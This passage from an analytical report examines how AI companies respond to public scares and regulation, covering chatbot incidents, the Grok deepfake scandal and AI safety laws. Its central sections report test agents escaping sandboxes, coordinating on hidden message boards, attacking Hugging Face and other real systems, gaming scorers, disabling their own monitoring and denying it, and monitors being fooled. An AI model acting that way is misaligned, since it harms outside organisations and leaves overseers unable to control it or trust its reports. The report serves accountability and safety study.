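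In a group of 56, that is about 41 people who expected responsible practice to pay and 8 who thought they were good at assessing risk. So at least 33 expected it to pay but did not rate themselves as good at assessing risk. Such investors are likely to favour the company that describes its precautions most convincingly, which may not be the company with the best precautions.

The survey is small, and the people who answered it were probably more interested in the subject than most investors. Reframe Venture, one of the organisers, used its newsletter to invite any venture investor to take part, and hoped for 100 responses. Even a random sample of 56 would leave a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on the 73 per cent. Reframe also offers investors training in responsible AI, so it has some interest in finding that they believe in the subject but know too little about it. "Responsible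 AI" is also a broad term that covers matters such as data handling as well as severe hazards. The survey is therefore better evidence of a gap between investors' beliefs and their skills than of how many investors hold those beliefs.

Developers could try to close this gap by publishing more about their models' faults. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that does so gives regulators, competitors and people who want to sue it a list of its weaknesses, while a rival that says little avoids these risks. Outsiders can't easily verify what a company publishes, so the company may not gain much trust in return.

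They propose that independent bodies certify AI systems, judging them by their effects in use as well as by tests before release. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that sets up a pilot scheme for organisations to check whether AI systems meet safety goals set by the state. A reliable certificate would let buyers and investors reward safety without being able to judge it themselves, much as a driver can use a crash rating without understanding how a car is built. However, the authors accept that certificates may change little if buyers don't care enough about them, so they want purchasing rules, investors' checks and insurance prices to take certification into account.

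## What do AI developers change after a system frightens people?

Some alarming behaviours are harder to fix than GPT-4o's flattery. A developer can hide the behaviour, put barriers around the system to limit the damage, or change what causes the behaviour. Barriers can make a system much less hazardous even if the model itself is no better, but they work only where someone has thought to build them.

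### Three alarming chatbots

After Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist in February 2023, Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges the day after the article appeared. The company had noticed that long conversations could confuse the model, so the limit made strange replies rarer without changing the model. Microsoft began to relax the limit within a week and allowed 30 exchanges by June. It had presumably improved something by then, but outsiders could hardly tell what. A year later, users talked the chatbot's successor, Copilot, into demanding that they worship it. The 2023 scare doesn't seem to have driven customers away, since Microsoft announced three weeks after the article that Bing had passed 100 million daily users.

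On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks on the social network X. That day, the company started deleting the posts and stopped Grok from replying in text. Four days later it apologised and blamed a change to the software around the model. For 16 hours, Grok had been using old instructions to be blunt and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist. Removing those instructions dealt with the immediate cause but did not explain why a few lines of text were enough to make the model praise Hitler.

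xAI had to change Grok's instructions again within days. When people asked the new version for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the scandal and gave Hitler's name. The company had also made promises after an earlier scandal in May, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. It had blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions and promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, which didn't prevent the July posts. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content, but less than a week after the posts the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Another scandal, over sexualised images, followed that winter.

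Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, added protections in stages over 13 months. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company announced new warnings the same day, and later added a more cautious model for teenagers and reports for parents. More families sued, and in November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters.

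The ban keeps teenagers away from the hazard if the age checks work, but adults can still form the same kind of attachment. It also cost the company some business. Character.AI said fewer than 10 per cent of its users were under 18, and its chief executive expected some of them to leave. In January 2026 the company and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle several of the cases. It took repeated lawsuits to bring about the ban, which is the clearest example here of a company turning away customers for safety.

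### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The people who complained about those chatbots could see what the chatbots had said. In July 2026 the alarming behaviour happened inside OpenAI, in a test that involved no customers.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well AI agents can attack software. Each agent must use a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to have no internet access. It also turned off the safeguards that normally make its models refuse such work, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

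OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to training runs in May. One agent could not finish its task because a file was missing, so it left a request for the file on a shared service that supplied the agents with software. Other agents found the request, and agents that were meant to work separately began using the service to exchange messages. By late May, some had also used it to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed both problems.

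On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. OpenAI's technical report says that responders connected it with a message board used by agents in an ExploitGym test, and that on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents sent so much traffic that the service broke down. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the routes to the internet that it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another route and started a new message board.

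METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the new board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents coordinated the work of others. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. They exploited previously unknown flaws in the platform's software and used login details that people had left exposed online, which let them run commands on its servers and obtain a limited amount of private data.

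OpenAI at first reported that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Many had impossible tasks and had already worked out their flags by cheating. Their written reasoning shows they expected a scorer to read the record of their work and reject a flag they had not obtained in the intended way. But OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

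OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. But METR found that 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90 per cent of them soon joined it.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion a day later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion until about a week after it happened.

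OpenAI already had tools that might have prevented the break-in. When the company repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, its models' tendency to attack other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but had not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Testing the models' ability to attack was a good reason to switch off their refusals, but it hardly justified leaving the agents unmonitored. OpenAI had put its strongest protections on the products it sold, and their absence from the tests harmed an outside company, as we would expect if commercial pressure mostly protects customers.

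### What OpenAI promised and what it changed

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) promised tighter controls even if they slowed its research, stronger protections during training and testing, and a technical report. A week later it said METR and Redwood would assess the models' behaviour. It published the report on 26 August, the same day as METR's findings, so it kept its disclosure promises fairly promptly.

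The practical changes were expensive. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run for longer. It moved risky work into more isolated sandboxes and began monitoring all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. Staff are supposed to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

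Those measures are meant to block or detect the behaviour. OpenAI also tried to change the behaviour itself, after finding that training had probably encouraged it. In one run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, training rewarded agents for searching for hidden files and probing the systems around them, and they did so increasingly often. The company now rewards agents for recognising that a task is broken and for asking for help or stopping safely. It also trains them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

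Some early evidence suggests that this worked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a simulation based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of runs without production safeguards. Astra, a newer and more capable model, never tried to. But OpenAI designed the test around a fault it knew about, and a model that passes it could still misbehave in a situation nobody has thought to simulate.

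OpenAI did not attribute all these changes to the scare. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company had also found that Astra might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. Its safety framework, a published statement of which dangers it tests for and how it will respond to them, committed it to pausing development after such a finding. The pause may therefore have resulted as much from this earlier commitment as from bad publicity. The pause was also limited. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or staging some of their work but not stopping, and OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August.

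### Did the fault return?

Agents at OpenAI continued to exceed their permissions. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported in late September that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after an agent bypassed internet restrictions to use a public chatbot. In October, the company disclosed that agents had weakened its internal monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

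Both episodes were much smaller than the July attack, so the barriers may well be limiting the damage. But at least some models still seem to have the tendency to pursue a task beyond what anyone has authorised. The October case is also awkward for a company that had made monitoring one of its main fixes.

In September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had shown more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done. The company plans to keep the underlying model, retrain it with rewards for the right behaviour and look for the root cause of the problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1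 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

After the GPT-4o affair, OpenAI promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when other results looked good, and here it kept that promise. The decision came just before its developer conference and on the day Anthropic released a new model, so it probably had a commercial cost. It is good evidence that companies can learn from a scare. Still, OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny that week, with a Senate hearing on rogue agents approaching and Florida's attorney general asking a court to restrict its new models. Business customers would also have disliked an agent that lied about its work, so we would expect the same decision from Gooen's argument about commercial pressure.

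### California sues

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. According to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The suit claims that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its work, which would break the state's unfair competition law, and that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large.

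OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer had found. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that these were cases in which OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents during testing. Nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks, and no court has yet ruled on either side's claim.

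The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations and fined both OpenAI organisations named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, far too little to affect the company's decisions. A court could count violations differently, for example by counting misleading statements. It would be more serious for OpenAI if a judge ordered it to change how it tests models and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. A court order could also protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, whose safety OpenAI's customers had little reason to pay for.

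States other than California are also involved. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a group of state attorneys general has also demanded answers about the breach.

The episode has taken up OpenAI's computing power and research time and caused it legal trouble, but there is no good public evidence on whether the company lost any customers over it. OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data or how its products worked, so customers who cared only about their own service had little reason to leave.

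### Anthropic's four intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published nine days after OpenAI's announcement, describes how its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In August the company found a fourth intrusion, from January, that its first search had missed. It disclosed this intrusion in September.

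An outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used information from one of them to get into a security company's database. Unlike OpenAI's agents, each Claude model worked alone.

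In July, Anthropic thought that these were mainly operational failures and that Claude had attacked real systems because it took them for part of the exercise. If so, fixing the configuration would have solved most of the problem. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, then ran the model again from that point. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

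Anthropic changed both its test environments and its training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company paused its cybersecurity tests, moved the risky ones into stronger sandboxes and added a monitor that can block an action before it happens. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that each task is solvable, and to instruct a model not to use the internet rather than only saying that it has no access. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

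To investigate what caused the real incidents, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that could reward cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems more readily than Anthropic's released models. This supports the idea that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but the company found no single cause for the real incidents.

Anthropic's newer models are better but still have the problem. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet. Anthropic also tested monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards, but a safeguard that relies on a model's own account can fail when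 that account is wrong. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded them that nothing real was at stake.

There is no good evidence of lost business here either, and Anthropic was able to sell its shares to the public in November.

### Learning, or repairs sized to the publicity?

OpenAI's timeline is the best evidence for the cynical reading. In late May, staff noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, and OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signs. In June, responders found similar behaviour and let the test continue. In early July, after the agents broke an internal service, the company patched it and resumed testing within two days. OpenAI introduced the long pause and the costly monitoring only after another company announced a break-in.

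But the damage and the publicity were growing at the same time, so the timeline can't show which of them led OpenAI to act. Poor communication also mattered. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July breakdown did not realise the message board existed or how much the communication between agents mattered. If so, nobody knowingly left the hazard alone until the press found out, though the result for Hugging Face was the same.

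Anthropic's record better supports the hopeful reading. In February 2026 its staff discarded three days of training after noticing that a model had begun to game its rewards. In April they froze changes to their training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It did all this months before the public scare. Yet it paid too little attention to tests run by outside partners and discovered its own intrusions only after reading about OpenAI's.

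So the two readings are compatible. A public fright seems to strongly influence when companies look for faults and how much they spend on repairs. Whether those repairs address the cause depends more on how well the companies understand their models. Microsoft could shorten conversations within a day, but after weeks of investigation Anthropic still couldn't say exactly why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

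These five cases are also a biased sample, because a fault has to be noticed before it can frighten anyone or be repaired. Even if companies usually respond to the faults they know of, we can't infer from that how many they have missed. The January intrusion involving Claude went undetected for months. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious as the four, which is somewhat reassuring. But both of its searches relied on AI models to recognise an incident, so both could have missed the same kinds of incident.

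### The cost of owning up

Much of California's case rests on OpenAI's own disclosures, including the figure of 80 incidents. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cites OpenAI's report about agents disabling their monitoring and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A rival that never looked for such problems would have given the state much less evidence.

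Suppose a developer discovers a break-in that nobody else has noticed. Reporting it will cost $50 million in fines and legal fees, while hiding it will cost $500 million if the truth comes out. A company that cared only about money would stay silent if it put the chance of being found out below 10 per cent. It might also prefer not to search its records. Silence would hurt other developers too, since Anthropic found its intrusions because OpenAI had spoken up.

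That is a reason to punish concealment more heavily than honest reporting, but hardly a reason to excuse every company that confesses. Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI came forward, and Bonta says OpenAI still hasn't answered detailed questions about other incidents. In the example, doubling the cost of concealment to $1 billion would make silence worthwhile only if the chance of discovery were below 5 per cent. Lower penalties for prompt reports would have a similar effect.

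The same problem affects outside investigators. METR says it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting researchers in, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions in advance, and OpenAI could remove confidential information. METR says no important information was lost through these removals, but the questions did not cover OpenAI's repairs. The public therefore has a fairly independent account of what the agents did, but relies mostly on OpenAI's own account of whether it has fixed the cause.

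METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, suggested that the law should require companies to accept investigations of serious incidents, with the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. This would remove some of the advantage of keeping quiet, because companies could no longer avoid scrutiny by not inviting investigators.

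| Case | What alarmed people | Speed of response | Main repair | Did the fault return? | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bing, 2023** | Declarations of love and threats | A day after the main article | Shorter conversations (symptom) | Similar behaviour in Copilot a year later | No visible loss of users |
| **Grok, 2025** | Praise of Hitler | Same day; explanation in four days | New instructions (immediate cause) | A related fault within days | Some content blocked in Turkey; won a US defence contract |
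| **Character.AI, 2024–25** | A teenager's suicide and other alleged harm to minors | First measures the same day as the lawsuit; ban after 13 months | No open-ended chat for under-18s (exposure) | Unclear; depends on age checks | Some young users; legal settlements |
| **OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026** | Hundreds of agents attacking another company | Early warnings in May; major changes after the July attack | Isolation and monitoring (barriers); new training (possible causes) | Smaller breaches of permission by autumn | Delayed research, extra computing and lawsuits; effect on customers unknown |
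| **Anthropic's intrusions, 2026** | Claude models entering real systems | Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure; one case went unnoticed for months | Isolation and monitoring (barriers); new training (possible causes) | Less often in simulations, but still about 30 per cent of the time | Paused tests and training; effect on customers unknown |

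## How do AI developers respond to rules already in force?

Trim's second complaint in the LessWrong thread was that many AI companies, perhaps most, see regulations more like the rules of a board game than as signals about how they should behave, and will change or evade the rules if that benefits them. A keen player obeys the rules but feels no duty to do more than they require, and is pleased to find a move that the rule-makers overlooked.

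When a regulator is watching, a company that only wants its AI to seem safe will comply, as will one that wants to remove the hazard. They are easier to tell apart by how they act just outside the rule's reach, for example in a country without the law or on dangers the regulator doesn't test for.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and parts of their card details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not properly told people it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for training models on it. The chatbot also made false statements about real people, and nothing kept young children out. OpenAI took the service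 offline in Italy.

On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions, seven of them due by the end of the month. ChatGPT was back on 28 April (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*). The Garante's later decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024), lists what OpenAI had changed. The company published an explanation of how it trains its models on personal data and gave people forms for objecting to this or asking it to delete their data. It also began asking users their age.

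The age check relied on the date of birth the user typed in. It turned away anyone who admitted to being under 13 and required teenagers to confirm that a parent had agreed. The Garante had asked only for stated ages at that stage, so OpenAI was complying, but a ten-year-old could get in by lying. In September 2023 OpenAI told the Garante that an outside company, Yoti, would verify ages from identity documents or estimate them from a selfie.

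OpenAI made less progress with false statements about people. The Garante wanted OpenAI to correct these statements, or delete them if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI replied that it was still researching correction, and offered people a form and an email address. It had made the changes to its website in less than three weeks, but its model could still make false statements about people.

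The ninth condition required OpenAI to run a publicity campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with its contents agreed with the Garante in advance. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI reported that its chief technology officer had given a newspaper interview and that it had bought space in two papers, put up a web page and started on a video. The Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand.

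However, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI applied its main changes across Europe, although the order covered only Italy. This counts somewhat against Trim. But the same privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies throughout the European Union, and other national authorities were opening investigations, so OpenAI may simply have wanted to avoid being blocked again.

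In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month publicity campaign. A court in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European office leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no European office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had begun formal proceedings. The court ruled that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland.

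PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital marketing, argues that this system encourages companies to settle wherever enforcement is slowest. It notes that OpenAI registered the Irish subsidiary four days after the data breach. But the registration also came six days before the Garante's first order, and many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. The court made no finding about OpenAI's motives. The case is weak evidence that OpenAI dodged the rules on purpose, but much better evidence that a penalty can disappear before any court has judged the conduct behind it.

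According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), this was the only final GDPR decision any European authority had reached about the launch of ChatGPT. The article still credits the block with real changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used. It gives two more examples, both from Ireland. In 2024 Meta paused its plans to train its models on Europeans' public posts, then resumed them nearly a year later with clearer notices, better ways to object and some technical protections. X agreed permanently to stop using Europeans' public posts to train Grok after the Irish authority took it to court. In all three cases, the company gave way when a regulator blocked, or threatened to block, something it wanted to do, and any fines came later.

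The block reduced some of the hazard, since people gained a way to keep their data out of training. There seem to be no figures on how many young children the age check kept out or whether the chatbot produced fewer false statements about Italians afterwards.

### Grok's limits by country

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly from its X account. On 31 December Elon Musk, who controlled both X and xAI, shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests soared. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the next nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before.

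They estimated that at least 41 per cent, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were more than three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. It scaled up the figure for children from 101 found in a random sample of 20,000 images. Its definition of "sexualised" included people in swimwear, which partly explains the higher total.

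The harm fell mostly on people who appeared in these pictures without having asked for them, so the company had little commercial reason to stop. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the platform's history and did not mention the images.

Governments applied the pressure instead. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January. On 8 January X restricted Grok's image-making on the platform to paying users. According to The Week's *Why X faces UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* (2026), the number of images fell sharply, but the British prime minister's office complained that X had turned unlawful images into "a premium service". Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

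On 14 January X announced two further limits. It said it had stopped Grok's account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users. It would also block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to DW. The second limit is almost exactly what Trim's claim predicts, because the harm to the woman in the picture doesn't depend on which country the user is in. The first went further than the law in many places required. SpaceDaily noted that it was unclear where the block applied, and the Philippines still banned Grok after the announcement.

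The new limits also applied only to the product that had caused the outcry, Grok's account on X. Conger and colleagues found on 22 January that the account mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website went on producing sexual images in private.

For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves in ordinary clothes and asked it for sexualised versions. Between 14 and 16 January it complied with 45 of 55 requests, according to dev.ua. In 31 of those cases the reporters had told it that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 that the picture would be used to humiliate them. In a second test in late January, it complied with 29 of 43 requests. The rate fell from 82 to 67 per cent, but with so few requests the fall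 could be due to chance.

The limits greatly reduced one hazard, the public flood of images, but did much less to restrict the ability to make them. A private picture does no harm until somebody shares it, which the user can easily do by posting it elsewhere.

In Britain, Ofcom could not investigate the making of illegal images in the separate app, because the Online Safety Act has gaps in how it covers chatbots. Ofcom said in October 2026 that xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, had nonetheless restricted the app around the time the investigation opened, so that people could not use it to make or view images of real people in revealing clothes. If so, the company did more than British law could force it to do, which counts against the board-game view. But Ofcom's account is hard to reconcile with what the reporters found in January. The restriction may have come later that month, applied only in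 some places or worked badly.

Later, SpaceXAI stopped people with British internet addresses from using the app's image generator for pornography, and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with users in Britain. Ofcom had asked for this to protect children. These restrictions don't protect children in countries whose regulators haven't asked for them, and British children can get around them with software that disguises their location. Nine months after opening its investigation of X, Ofcom had still not decided whether the company broke the law.

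### The European ban

Partly because of the Grok scandal, the European Union banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. According to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), the ban also covers services that lack sufficient safeguards against such misuse. A general chatbot such as Grok can therefore fall under the ban even if nobody designed it to undress people.

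The rule closes one of the gaps that X used in January, because it applies to the AI system itself, whether the system posts its images publicly or delivers them privately. The gap between countries remains, since a company could comply by identifying European users and leaving the system unchanged for everyone else.

The European Union's ban on sexualized deepfakes is too new for anyone to know how much it will reduce the harm. On its first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to figures from the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators to enforce the AI Act. Small websites hosted abroad may largely ignore the law. The law professor Philipp Hacker, quoted by Entrevue, expects it to at least make large companies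 think harder about safeguards. That seems plausible, since these companies have European sales to lose.

### Publishing what the law asks for

The rules for the most severe dangers mostly require a developer to write down how it manages them, publish part of that plan and follow it. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most such efforts were still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions had begun to require them by law.

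California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who report serious dangers. A company that breaks its own framework or makes misleading claims about these risks can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

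The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer that signs the chapter promises to test for these, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and send its framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest, particularly the part about copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but must find another way to show that it does.

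Neither the European code nor the California law specifies how safe a model must be. Under the European code, developers largely choose their own limits for acceptable risk. California can fine a company for falling short of its own promises, so a company is less likely to be fined if it promises little.

In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53. The framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic kept its older safety policy as a separate, voluntary document for practices that might go beyond the law. A fair reason to keep the two separate is that a company may set itself more ambitious goals if missing one doesn't put it in court. But the separation also makes the more ambitious promises harder for California to enforce.

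In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's ability to help with cyberattacks as high. The group said that the company's own framework therefore required extra safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI answered that the framework required them only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said that it would clarify it.

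The possible fine of $1 million was small, since a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year earns that in about 26 minutes. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or $600 million for the same company.

### What the reviewers found

Two organisations have graded developers on their safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of outside experts to grade companies on areas such as risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well companies manage risk.

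| Developer | EU code of practice | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Signed | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 35% |
| **OpenAI** | Signed | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 33% |
| **Google DeepMind** | Signed | 1.76 (C−) | 2.08 (C) | 20% |
| **xAI** | Safety chapter only | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 18% |
| **Meta** | Refused | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 22% |

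The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, between the institute's two sets of grades. The grades of the three companies that signed the whole code rose by 0.19 on average, while Meta's rose by 0.04 and xAI's fell slightly. One would expect this if the code helped, but five companies are a small sample, and the institute changed some of its questions. The companies that signed were also already ahead, so they may have both signed and improved because they cared more to begin with.

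None of the companies did well at planning for the worst dangers. In both rounds, the institute's panel gave no company more than a D for "existential safety", which covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling systems smarter than people. SaferAI scored 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, and the results ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best practice from each of the others would have scored only 52 per cent.

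All these grades date from before SB 53 took effect, and they measure policies and published evidence more than harm. The two companies with the best grades, Anthropic and OpenAI, both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's case raises particular doubts about SB 53, which requires frameworks to cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that models evade oversight. The law had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI's best monitors didn't cover.

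The law's reporting duty also has a gap here. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company that followed only the letter of the law could find good arguments for not reporting a similar attack.

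### What disclosure and minimum standards can do

Even so, these rules have changed what developers can do without breaking the law. In March 2025 Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available without a safety report and published one only weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused it of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report and published one in August, after researchers at rival companies complained publicly. SB 53 now requires a large developer to publish its report by the time it releases a new model, so publishing late is now illegal rather than just embarrassing.

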